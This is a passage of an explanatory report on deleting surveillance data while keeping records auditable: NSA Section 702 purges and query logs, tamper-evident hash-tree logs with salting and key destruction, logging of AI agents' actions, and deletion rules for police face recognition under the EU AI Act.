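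| Domestic messages from authorized surveillance | Keep a few fields | Keep information for collection avoidance, with the restrictions proposed in October |
| Irrelevant messages about Americans, and protected messages between lawyers and clients | Keep a few fields | Delete |

The work would have three phases. The NSA had already started age-off, which would remove some of the unlawfully collected data because they were old. Next, it would change its purge process to remove newly identified items from both systems. Last, it would delete the remaining old items.

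The last phase was difficult because the NSA's purge process had never distinguished domestic messages, which the agency could now keep for collection avoidance, from everything else it had to destroy. The NSA had no simple way to sort the items on its Master Purge List by the reason they were listed. A reason code in each entry would have made the task much easier. Any organization that keeps a record of deletions should include the reason for each one, because the rule that required a deletion may later change or turn out to have an exception.

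The court had obtained a promise of deletion, but the data would stay in both systems until the NSA finished sorting, and staff would go on using the systems as they had before July 2015. The public copy leaves out the expected completion dates.

The plan also let the NSA keep some information about what had happened when it made an innocent mistake, as with the traveler from Lisbon, but generally required it to delete the data when it had carried out surveillance without authority. A court could still read the NSA's notice of the violation and its quarterly compliance reports. But if the court doubted the NSA's explanation, the messages and alerts that might have contradicted it would be gone.

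This loss is reasonable because it protects the people whose messages the NSA had no right to collect. But it makes the notice to the court more important, because the notice may be the only detailed account left. The NSA would write the notice before purging the data, so an outside reviewer could check it against the data until the purge.

### Records of who searched for Americans

The next dispute was about what the law calls U.S.-person queries, in which NSA analysts search collected messages for an American's name, phone number or email address. The rules in force in 2016 prohibited such queries on upstream internet data.

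On October 24, 2016, two days before its deadline for ruling on that year's certifications, the court learned that analysts had been breaking this rule much more often than the government had disclosed. The NSA's inspector general and its compliance office had found the violations in their own checks. The court extended its review because it couldn't tell whether the rules would work in practice. In January it was still not satisfied that the government understood the scope of the problem.

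In March 2017 the NSA stopped collecting upstream messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from one. It also announced that it would delete most of the upstream data it already had. The deletion removed messages that analysts should not have searched, but it also meant that nobody could later repeat the forbidden searches to see what they had turned up.

In January 2018 Congress required each agency to have separate rules on queries, including a way to keep a record of every U.S.-person query term. The record resembles the metadata-only logs of other systems. It can show that someone searched for a particular American, even after the NSA has deleted the messages the search found. But query records can expire too, and the NSA's 2015 plan for the second compliance system included old ones in the data to age off.

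*FISA Violations*, a compilation of incidents, reports that the FBI had stored FISA data in repositories that could not track queries or log access. It adds that the court cannot check compliance independently and has to rely on what the agencies report. An agency may have little to report about a repository that has no log.

When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for U.S.-person queries into law. It also required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, each search that the FBI identified as a U.S.-person query. ODNI (2025) released the court's first opinion on the changes in May 2025.

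The number of recorded FBI searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, according to figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. ODNI described the 2025 increase as slight.

### Filter tools and a secret ruling

These figures count only what an agency treats as a query. On March 17, 2026, the court renewed the program for another year but objected to tools analysts were using to process raw messages. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the FBI and NSA had filters that could pick out information about people who had communicated with foreign targets. The court told the agencies to redesign the filters to follow the rules for queries about Americans.

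An analyst could open all of one target's messages, which doesn't require an American's name, and then filter the list to those exchanged with a particular American. This gives the same result as searching for the American directly. But if the software treats the filter as a display setting rather than a query, it may record no query term, require no approval and leave nothing to audit.

The ruling is still secret. Opinions with significant legal interpretations are supposed to become public within 180 days. ODNI (2025) released the court's March 2025 opinion on September 12 of that year, two days before the deadline, along with the rules on retention and queries. The 2026 opinion was due by September 13. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued on November 24 for its release and announced the suit the next day. The opinion was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued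 (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, for the first time since 2008, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*. Collection continues because the law allows it until the court's latest approval expires. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this will happen on March 17, 2027. The court approves the rules on purging and queries together with the collection, so those rules should remain in force at least as long.

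In early December 2026 Congress was considering whether to restore the law through the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil-society groups wanted Congress to require a warrant or other court order before anyone searches for Americans' private messages. A judge would then have a copy of the application, creating a record outside the agency. The requirement would not help with a search that the agency didn't count as a query.

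### AI tools that work on this data

The campaign group Restore the Fourth quotes a news report that the AI company Anthropic told the Pentagon it was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models for this kind of surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. As far as is publicly known, such tools are subject only to the general rules on queries and purging.

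Those rules define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Americans' communications from storage. An analyst who types an American's name into a model connected to the database is plainly making a query. But if the analyst asks who has been helping a target get a visa, the software might look for messages with a similar meaning and return an American's emails. Because the analyst didn't enter an American's name, the record of U.S.-person query terms could stay empty.

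An AI agent complicates this because it writes its own searches. It could start with a permitted question about a foreigner, find an American's name in the results, and search for that name next. The agency would have to log every search the agent made, not just the analyst's prompt. It would also have to decide whether a supervisor's approval of the original question covered the later searches.

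A model also makes purging harder, because its software may copy a message into a search index, a cached prompt and a summary. Under the approach McLaughlin approved in 2010, the NSA has to purge every copy it can trace to the original, so the software should store the message's identifier with everything it derives from the message. The NSA could then use the Master Purge List to find the copies.

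If a model summarizes 20 messages and one of them later goes on the list, deleting the summary would destroy lawful work, but keeping it might preserve the purged message in other words. The NSA had much the same problem in 2010 with its finished intelligence reports, but people wrote those one at a time, while a model can produce thousands of summaries a day. If an agency trained a model on the messages themselves, the model would contain no separate copy of each message to delete. The surest way to remove one message's influence would be to retrain the model without it.

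## Tamper-evident logs that allow deletion

An agency can delete a message and still keep proof that the message was once in its records. It builds the log from hashes of the entries and keeps the hashes after deleting the text. What else the agency keeps determines how much the log can later prove and how much it reveals.

### The history tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a log designed for use when nobody trusts its keeper. The log is stored as a history tree, a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. After each new entry, the keeper signs the new root and sends it out. Auditors can then demand proof that an entry is in the log, or that a later root extends an earlier one without changing past entries.

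Here is a tree with eight entries, X₁ to X₈. The two digits after each N are the first and last entries it covers.

L₁ = H(0 ‖ X₁), and likewise up to L₈
N₁₂ = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂), and likewise N₃₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈
N₁₄ = H(1 ‖ N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)
N₅₈ = H(1 ‖ N₅₆ ‖ N₇₈)
R = H(1 ‖ N₁₄ ‖ N₅₈)

The 0 and the 1 prevent a dishonest keeper from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose the keeper has to delete the prompt X₅. The keeper erases X₅ but keeps L₅. An auditor hashes the seven surviving entries, takes L₅ from the keeper, and computes the rest of the tree. N₅₆ depends only on L₅ and L₆, so it is unchanged, and so is R. If the keeper had supplied a false L₅, the auditor's R would not match the witness's copy.

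Proving that X₆ is in the log takes three hashes: L₅, N₇₈ and N₁₄. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. A proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million entries, with searchable labels stored beside each hash, and their proofs averaged 3,100 bytes. With a hash chain of that length, a proof would have needed 40 million hashes on average.

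The second kind of proof can be even shorter. When the log had only four entries, its root was N₁₄, and the witness kept a copy. Now the keeper sends the witness N₅₈ and R. The witness calculates H(1 ‖ N₁₄ ‖ N₅₈), gets R, and knows that the first four entries are unchanged. The witness has seen none of the entries, and the proof works even though X₅ has been deleted.

Crosby and Wallach suggested storing the text of the entries separately from the tree. They envisioned write-once storage for both, which suits a log that nobody may change. An agency that must delete data can keep the tree on write-once hardware, but it needs erasable storage for the text.

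### Deleting entries in bulk

When millions of entries expire on the same day, keeping a hash for each one is wasteful. Crosby and Wallach avoid this by attaching labels to the entries and carrying them up the tree. For age-off, the label could be an expiry date. Each node would carry the latest expiry date of any entry beneath it, and the hash above would cover that date. Once that date has passed, the keeper can delete the whole branch and retain one hash and one date. An auditor can see from the date that the keeper no longer had to keep any of the deleted entries.

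In a test on four million events from their department's servers, they simulated deleting everything except the events from one machine. This removed 98.08% of the events and 95.1% of the tree.

After part of the log is deleted, the keeper can no longer produce proofs involving roots issued during that part, so auditors must finish any checks that use those roots before the deletion. Someone also has to check the entries' labels while the entries still exist, because a dishonest keeper could label an embarrassing entry to expire the next day.

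The keeper fixes the labels when writing the entry. This works for age-off, where the deletion date is known from the start, but not for purging, where the reason appears later. For example, an agency collecting a foreigner's email in Lisbon doesn't know that the target will later fly to Boston. For a purge, the keeper can erase the text of the entry, keep its hash, and add a new entry that records who ordered the deletion, when, and under which rule.

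### Guessing the text behind a hash

Erasing X₅ while keeping L₅ may leave X₅ recoverable. Suppose an outsider obtains L₅ and knows that the analysts on this network often ask about foreign ports. There might be 5,000 ports and 2,000 likely ways to phrase the question, which makes ten million candidate prompts. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second can test them all in a hundredth of a second. If one of them produces L₅, the outsider has the exact text.

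European privacy regulators worry about the same weakness. On July 7, the European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines warn that a hash without a salt or secret key generally does too little to keep data confidential on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and nobody can easily erase.

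With a random salt s₅, the entry has two layers. Writing m₅ for the prompt and d₅ for its metadata:

c₅ = H(s₅ ‖ m₅)
L₅ = H(0 ‖ d₅ ‖ c₅)

The log holds d₅ and c₅, while the prompt and the salt stay in a controlled enclave. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Testing one candidate prompt with all of them, at a billion per second, would take about 10²² years.

Every entry needs a fresh salt. If two entries shared a salt, identical prompts would produce identical commitments, and revealing the salt for one entry would expose the other to guessing. If the law also requires deletion of the metadata, as it did for the NSA's phone records, the keeper should salt d₅ too, because times and phone numbers are easy to guess.

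### Three deletion policies

The tree passes verification whatever happens to the prompt and the salt. What changes is how much an auditor can learn about the prompt.

| What the keeper retains | What an auditor can establish about the prompt | Who can still discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Content and salt | Its full text, and that nobody has changed it | Anyone with access to the enclave |
| Salt only | Whether a copy from elsewhere matches it exactly | Anyone with the salt who guesses correctly |
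| Neither | Only that the log committed to something at that point | Nobody, from the log |

Suppose that a year later someone finds a printout that appears to show user A17 asking the model about a journalist. If the agency kept both the content and the salt, an inspector can open the entry and read what A17 typed.

If it kept only the salt, the inspector hashes the printout's text with the salt and compares the result with c₅. A match shows that the log recorded exactly this prompt, but a mismatch shows much less, because changing a single comma would cause one.

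If the agency destroyed both, the inspector can establish only that A17 submitted something at 09:14. That protects a guilty analyst, but an innocent one cannot prove that the printout is fake.

Keeping only the salt hardly counts as deletion for short prompts, because whoever holds the salt can test the ten million candidates as quickly as if there were no salt. The policy works better for long documents, which nobody could guess word for word. An agency could also give the salts to a court and keep the log, so that neither could test guesses alone. Where the law requires the content to be destroyed, the safer reading is that the salt must be destroyed too.

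The European guidelines also discuss commitments that hide a value perfectly, so that no amount of computing power could recover it. But a keeper with enough computing power could open any such commitment to a different value. A large quantum computer would make this possible for Pedersen commitments, the best-known kind. The designer of a log that must last for decades therefore has to choose whether to accept more risk to secrecy or to integrity.

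### Deletion by destroying a key

Erasing a prompt from a disk, its mirror copies and backup tapes is slow and easy to get wrong. The keeper can instead encrypt each prompt with a separate key and destroy that key when the prompt must be deleted. The encrypted copies can stay. A million 32-byte keys take up 32 megabytes, which is small enough to guard closely.

The technique is called cryptographic erase. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) updated the US government's 2014 guidance on it. According to NIST (2025), the new edition covers more kinds of key, adds advice on erasing keys, and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device might be acceptable. Outside management matters because copies of a key may remain on the systems it has passed through.

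Backups are the main difficulty. The key store needs them, since losing it would delete every prompt at once, but restoring a backup can undo a deletion. If the keeper backs up the store every night and retains each copy for 30 days, a key destroyed on May 1 is recoverable until the end of the month, so the deletion isn't complete until then. The keeper also needs a list of destroyed keys, like the NSA's Master Purge List, to check after restoring a backup.

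Destroying a key affects only the copies encrypted under that key. If the analyst pasted the model's answer into an email, the email survives. The encrypted text also stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption algorithm, as PPC Land notes.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log for AI agents that calculates its keys instead of storing them. A standard function called HKDF turns one secret into many keys:

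key for batch t = HKDF(master secret, t)
key for event i in batch t = HKDF(key for batch t, i)

An auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the rest. This arrangement is good for showing selected entries but bad for deleting them. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the keeper can recalculate the event's key from it. Destroying the batch key doesn't help either, because the keeper can regenerate it from the master secret, and destroying the master secret would erase the entire log's content. An agency that expects to delete single entries should give each one an independent random key.

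Their log also keeps a hash of the unencrypted content, and the published design adds no salt. After the key is gone, someone could still guess a short, predictable entry and check the guess against the hash.

### What a metadata-only AI record contains

If the agency destroys both the prompt and the salt, it has only the metadata left. The record for the analyst's question about ships in a port might look like this. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

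| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | A17 | Who used the system? |
| Time | 09:14:02 | What happened before and after? |
| Model version | Hash of the model's files | Did a model with a known fault handle the request? |
| Policy version | Filter rules, edition 12 | Which rules applied that day? |
| Tool names | Document search, ship registry | Did the model use a tool closed to this user? |
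| Filter verdicts | Prompt allowed, output allowed | Did the filter step in? |
| Token counts | 41 typed, 6,200 retrieved, 380 written | Did someone extract unusual amounts of text? |

These fields can support an investigation. If edition 12 of the filter turns out to have a flaw, the agency can list every request that edition handled. If A17 usually receives 400 tokens at a time and one night receives 400,000, a supervisor can ask why.

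Finding out what A17 asked or what the model answered still requires the text. After the agency repairs edition 12, nobody can run the corrected filter on the deleted prompts to find out what the faulty version missed.

Logs of agents need more fields, because agents act as well as answer. The log designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues records the action the model proposed, the rule used to check it, any human approval, the action that ran, what changed as a result, the sources and code involved, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant match.

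Most of those fields contain content, so Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt them and leave only items such as the time and the tool's name readable. Even these can leak information. For example, a request to the ship registry followed by a very long answer shows roughly what A17 was working on. An agency can reduce the leak by rounding token counts and grouping tools under general names, but this makes unusual behavior harder to spot.

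### Whether a run can be repeated

If the agency keeps the prompt but deletes the output, running the prompt again may produce a different answer, even when the agency also keeps the model's exact files, the settings and the documents the software retrieved.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) asked three commercially hosted models whether an AI agent should be allowed to carry out a given action, running each of 150 cases five times. The models ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word, but repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. One known cause of such differences is that hosted services process requests in groups of varying size, which changes how the hardware rounds numbers. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses, and everything after that word may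 then change too.

Rerunning a prompt can indicate how a model tends to answer it, but only the saved output shows what the analyst read. If a rule lets an agency keep either the prompt or the output but not both, the prompt is better evidence of what the user intended, while the output is better evidence of what the model did and is the one nobody can reliably recreate.

### Records of a fixed size

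A log can keep hashes of the prompt and output even if the text must be deleted. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) describes a record used for AI in medicine and finance that consists of eight 32-byte hashes and a signature. The hashes cover the job's identifier, the model, the code, the input, the output, the policy in force, the computing environment, and a link to the previous record. With an ordinary signature, the record takes up 320 bytes however long the prompt is, so its length reveals nothing about the text.

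This design hides even the metadata. An auditor can check a copy of the model, the policy or the prompt against the record, but without a copy learns almost nothing. An agency that wants to know who used the system on a given day would also need a readable log.

In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) measured a server producing 35,000 such records a second on one processor core and 280,000 on 16 cores. Kao also proved that nobody can forge a record, or make one fit two different events, without breaking the hash function or the signature.

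Neither proof concerns secrecy. The construction hashes each field directly and doesn't require a salt, so if an agency has 50 policies, an outsider can find out which one applied in at most 50 guesses. Kao leaves the encoding of fields to each system's designers and warns that poor choices could undermine privacy.

Hospitals and banks may keep these records for 10 to 30 years, and a future quantum computer could forge today's signatures. Kao's layout allows up to 256 bytes for a signature, but ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant standard in the United States, needs at least 2,420. With ML-DSA, a million records would take up about 2.7 gigabytes instead of 320 megabytes, which is still cheap to store.

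### Events that never reach the log

A gap in a log can also be an accident. When Jing let two programs write to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records vanished without an error message. With eight programs, 31.32% vanished.

A crash can have the same effect. Software often confirms that it has saved something while the data are still in memory, because waiting for the disk takes time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each AI request against a policy and returns its decision with a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached the disk. The log contains commitments and selected metadata but no prompts. The prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting for the disk, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited each time, it handled about 240 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds.

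If the keeper denies that entry 5 ever existed, user A17 can prove otherwise with a receipt for it. But Beshane lists several attacks that the prototype can't prevent by itself. A dishonest keeper could suppress recent records before sealing them into a tree, restore an older copy of the whole log, or maintain two versions of it.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested whether a log stays complete when the equipment around it fails. The system that keeps the log decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, and saves each decision before replying. Shaw crashed its database, froze it, cut its network connection and filled its disk, among other faults. A separate program listed every reply and compared the list with the log afterwards. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that the system returned.

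Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it reached the disk, and crashed the database in five more runs. Seven decisions disappeared, at least one in every run. All five hash chains still passed verification, because the missing entries were the newest.

Keeping the log complete had drawbacks. The system refused any request whose decision it couldn't save, so most work stopped during an outage. One customer's log could take about 58 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used. That would be plenty for 300 analysts who each submit a prompt a minute, but not for thousands of agents working much faster than people.

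Shaw also found 287 decisions in the log that the agent never received, and another 4,548 that arrived more than two seconds late, when the agent's software would already have given up. An entry that reads "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the action happened, so a log of agents' actions needs a second entry for the outcome.

None of this helps if an action bypasses the logging software. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't guarantee that every event reaches their recorder. They suggest that hardware could verify the software that agents must go through to use their tools, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

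### Missing tails and split views

An administrator can hide recent activity by deleting the last few entries in a log. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's shared screen. The filter's log records what it did and stores hashes instead of the text. Checking the hash chain detects edited or reordered entries, but a log with its last entries deleted still passes, and so does an empty one. The paper states this limit and doesn't present the log as protection against someone who controls the server.

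Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same blind spot by experiment. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes but missed the one at the last entry. Sealing the entries into a Merkle tree exposed all ten, as long as the verifier had the original tree's hashes.

The remedy is to give a witness the number of entries along with the root, as *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) proposes for small networked devices. A witness who knows that the log had eight entries on Monday will reject a log with six on Tuesday. Permitted deletion doesn't change the count, because a deleted entry leaves its hash in place.

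A keeper can also cheat by maintaining two versions of the log. Suppose an inspector general receives a version in which entry 5 shows A17 searching for a journalist, and a court receives one in which entry 5 is a question about ships. Both versions are consistent and correctly signed, so neither recipient can detect the fraud alone. They can detect it by comparing roots, because honest copies of the same eight-entry log have the same root.

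Crosby and Wallach wanted users to pass each root on to auditors as soon as they received it, so that users couldn't later help the keeper rewrite their entries. The auditors would then compare roots and demand proof that each one extended the last. A keeper with two logs can't provide that proof across both. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, with the same tree and signed-root format as public logs of website certificates.

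### Witnesses for isolated networks

A witness to a classified log must be outside the keeper's control but can be inside the classification system. Every day, a court or an inspector general with a safe approved for Secret documents could receive a signed page with the date, the number of entries and the log's root (64 characters). The NSA already sends classified filings to the surveillance court, so a daily page would add little work.

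An administrator can rewrite anything logged since the last page went out. At one event a second, that window is about 17 minutes if a page goes out every thousand events, and a whole day if pages go out daily. A second server on the same network, run by different administrators, could collect the root every minute, with the daily page as a check on both.

Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer to publish roots on a blockchain, which they estimate would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events, because organizations in a dispute then don't need to have agreed on a neutral witness beforehand. Two branches of one government can agree on a witness in advance, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler services may be better in that case. An isolated network also has no connection to a blockchain.

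Sometimes the witness will have no clearance, as when a government wants to convince the public or a foreign inspector. An official must then decide whether the hash of a classified prompt is itself classified. People who copy, extract or summarize secret text must carry its classification forward, but a hash is not a copy, extract or summary in the ordinary sense. Still, outsiders can guess a short prompt and check the guess against its unsalted hash, which is a good reason to treat that hash as Secret. A salted hash reveals nothing useful as long as the salt stays inside the classified system, but an official could still decide that anything calculated from a secret is secret. According to PPC Land, the European Data Protection Board's guidelines are similarly strict and treat even a salted hash of personal data as personal data.

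Releasing only the root of the hash tree is safer than releasing the hashes of individual entries. To test a guess about one entry, an outsider would need the neighboring hash at every level, or would have to guess the whole log. Adding one long random entry to each batch makes guessing the whole log infeasible.

The number of entries is more sensitive, because a sudden rise could reveal that analysts are preparing for an operation. The keeper can hash the count with the root and a salt, release only the resulting hash, and disclose the count during an audit. The keeper can also send one hash at the same time every day, however busy the network is, so that the timing doesn't reveal changes in activity.

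Security officers would also worry that someone could smuggle data out disguised as a hash. Nobody can tell by looking at 32 random-seeming bytes whether they are a hash or an encrypted message, and one such message a day adds up to almost 12 kilobytes a year. A reviewer inside the network can recalculate the hash from the log before releasing it. A dishonest keeper could still leak a few bits by trying about a million salts until the first 20 bits of the hash matched part of a message, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong. If the reviewer adds a final random value after the keeper has fixed everything else, the keeper can no longer control the hash, unless the two are working together.

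## Police face recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires police face-recognition systems to log their matches. If a judge refuses to authorize a search, the police must delete data from that search. A log that keeps a marker in place of each deleted entry could satisfy both duties, but the Act doesn't mention such a log, and its wording leaves some doubt about how much of the log the police must delete.

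### Live searches and later ones

The 2024 Act covers systems that identify people by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A live search makes the comparison at once or after a short delay, while a later search uses pictures or video already recorded, as *Recital 17* explains. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that give EU lawmakers' reasons. They help courts interpret the Act's articles but create no duties of their own.

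Article 5 bars police from running live searches in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific threat to life or safety, or to locate a suspect in a serious crime. A country that wants to allow these exceptions must pass its own detailed rules, and a judge or an independent authority must authorize each use. In an urgent case, police may start without authorization if they request it within 24 hours. The current text of Article 5 appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

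In later searches, police looking for a particular suspect or convict must request authorization in advance or within 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They don't need it to first identify a potential suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". For example, detectives can run a security-camera picture of an unknown burglar through a database without a judge's approval, so no refusal can lead to deletion of the data.

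Article 26 sets a 48-hour limit for requesting authorization, but the Commission's non-binding summary and guidance from RTR, an Austrian regulator, both describe it as the limit for obtaining authorization. Neither Article 5 nor Article 26 gives the judge a deadline for answering, so unless national law sets one, the data can stay in police systems for as long as the request is pending.

### When the rules apply

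The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the current consolidated text dates from July 27, according to EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the wording of the logging and deletion rules but postponed most of them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

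| Rule | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on live searches, and deletion after a refusal | 5 | February 2, 2025 |
| Ability to log searches | 12 | December 2, 2027 |
| Keeping logs for at least six months | 19 and 26(6) | December 2, 2027 |
| Authorization of later searches, and deletion after a refusal | 26(10) | December 2, 2027 |

Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make older systems comply with the Act, unless someone significantly changes the design sooner. Whether a system counts as older depends on when the first unit of its model went on the market, so a police force could buy an old, unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

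The duty to delete data from a refused live search thus took effect almost three years before the duty to log live searches. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs police use of personal data, partly fills the gap by requiring automated systems to log when someone collects, consults, discloses or erases such data. But these logs don't have to include the image that produced a match.

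### What the log must contain

Article 12(3) sets a minimum for remote biometric identification. The system must be able to record:

- when each use started and ended;
- which reference database it searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- who verified the result.

Article 14(5) normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate. In that case, the last field might contain only one name.

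Article 12 concerns what the system is able to record. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, here the police.

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), includes a sample log for a system that recognizes employees' faces at work. The log stores an image of each face that produced a match, along with the person identified, the system's confidence, the camera and the location. The image is the most sensitive item and the most useful to a reviewer, who can use it to judge whether the match was wrong. AESIA lists integrity as a principle of good record-keeping, but Article 12 of the Act doesn't require a log to be tamper-evident.

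The minimum log also leaves out everyone who didn't match. Suppose cameras scan 30,000 travelers and the system produces 12 matches, nine of them wrong. The log contains the nine errors but not the 30,000 scans, so a supervisor can't calculate that the system wrongly flags about one traveler in 3,300. A supervisor also can't use the log to find a wanted person the system missed.

### An urgent search that a judge refuses

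In an invented case, police are looking for a murder suspect. At 18:00 on a Friday, an informant tells them that the suspect will take a train that evening. The police start a live face recognition search at the main station without waiting for authorization. At 18:40 the system reports a match and two officers confirm it, but when their colleagues stop the traveler, he is not the suspect. The police request authorization at 20:00. At 11:00 on Saturday, the judge refuses because the tip was too vague to justify scanning everyone in the station.

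The police must now stop the search and immediately delete "all the data, as well as the results and outputs of that use". Under Recital 35, which the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, this data includes input that the AI system captured directly during the search, but not input lawfully acquired under another law, which could include recordings from the station's ordinary security cameras.

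If the police had searched recorded footage on Saturday instead, the result would differ slightly, because the deletion rule for later searches is narrower, covering only "personal data linked to the use" of the system.

| Data | Refused live search | Refused later search |
|---|---|---|
| Face image stored in the log | Delete | Delete |
| Match and confidence score | Delete | Delete |
| Start and end times | Unclear, probably keep | Probably keep |
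| Name of the database searched | Unclear, probably keep | Probably keep |
| Names of the officers who confirmed the match | Unclear | Unclear |
| Original footage from ordinary security cameras | May stay if lawfully recorded | Probably may stay if lawfully recorded |
| The request and the judge's refusal | May stay | May stay |

The rules conflict most clearly over the face image, which the police must keep for at least six months under one rule and delete at once under another. Deletion should prevail, because the six-month minimum does not apply where EU law provides otherwise, and the deletion rules are EU law written for this situation. Deletion is also compatible with Article 12, since the system did record the match.

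It is less clear whether the police must delete the times and the name of the database. Read literally, "all the data" includes them. But Recital 35 mentions only captured input, results and outputs, although its list may not be complete. Article 5 also requires the police to notify two supervisors of each live use, and the supervisors' annual reports must include the number of authorization decisions and their results. The police could hardly account for a refused search if they had to erase every trace of it, so the Act is better read as exempting the times and the database name from deletion.

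The officers' names are also personal data linked to the search, so on a literal reading of the rule, the police would have to erase the record of who confirmed a wrong match. That would be strange, because the rule is meant to protect the people in front of the cameras. National lawmakers could settle the question by ordering the police to keep the names.

The penalties encourage police to delete data when in doubt. EduVerse lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. If a court treated a failure to delete as a breach of Article 5's prohibition, police could be fined more for keeping too much data than for keeping too little. Each country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined.

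### The traveler who was stopped

Deletion may hurt the person it is meant to protect. The traveler can complain to the supervisor, and the police report of the stop and the judge's refusal may survive, but without the image and the score, nobody can check whether the traveler looked like the suspect or whether the two officers were careless. The plaintiffs who sued over the NSA's phone records had a similar problem because their best evidence was in an archive they wanted destroyed.

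The Law Enforcement Directive may let police keep data that the AI Act would otherwise require them to delete. It requires police to restrict the use of personal data, instead of erasing them, when the data are needed as evidence. This would create a controlled enclave like the one for the phone records. Article 26(10) applies "without prejudice" to the directive, so if a later search is refused, the police could argue for locking the data away. The argument is weaker for live searches, because Recital 39 excludes them when it confirms that the directive's rules on biometric data continue to apply. Even for later searches the argument is risky, because Article 26(10) requires deletion and does not mention evidence.

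Neither deletion rule specifies how far the police must go in tracing copies. An officer may have sent the matched image to colleagues' phones, and the report on the stop may describe the match. The NSA had this problem when it purged intercepted messages, some of which it had already used in reports.

### Documents that stay on police premises

Each country must designate its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions, to supervise the police's use of these systems. *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) sets out the supervisor's powers. Providers must give the supervisor full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train and test the system. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved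 insufficient.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the provider of such a system, for example because they developed it, Article 78(3) requires the technical documentation to remain on their premises, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The supervisor can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see either. The rule doesn't apply if the police bought the system from a company and use it under the company's name, because the company is then the provider.

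This is a weak ban by place, because a cleared inspector may obtain a copy. The inspector can learn much more than someone watching a red or green light beside a warhead. The documentation should show how the designers tested the system's accuracy and which events the system logs. With the source code, the inspector could also check whether the delete command removes an image from every place where the software stores it.

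Documentation describes a system but doesn't show how officers used it on a particular day, so an inspector also needs the logs and the police's own files. Article 26(10) requires police to document every retrospective face recognition search in the relevant file and show that record to supervisory authorities on request. Police may withhold "sensitive operational data", meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardize criminal proceedings, and they will usually be the first to decide what qualifies. A data protection authority may be able to see more by using its separate powers under the Law Enforcement Directive.

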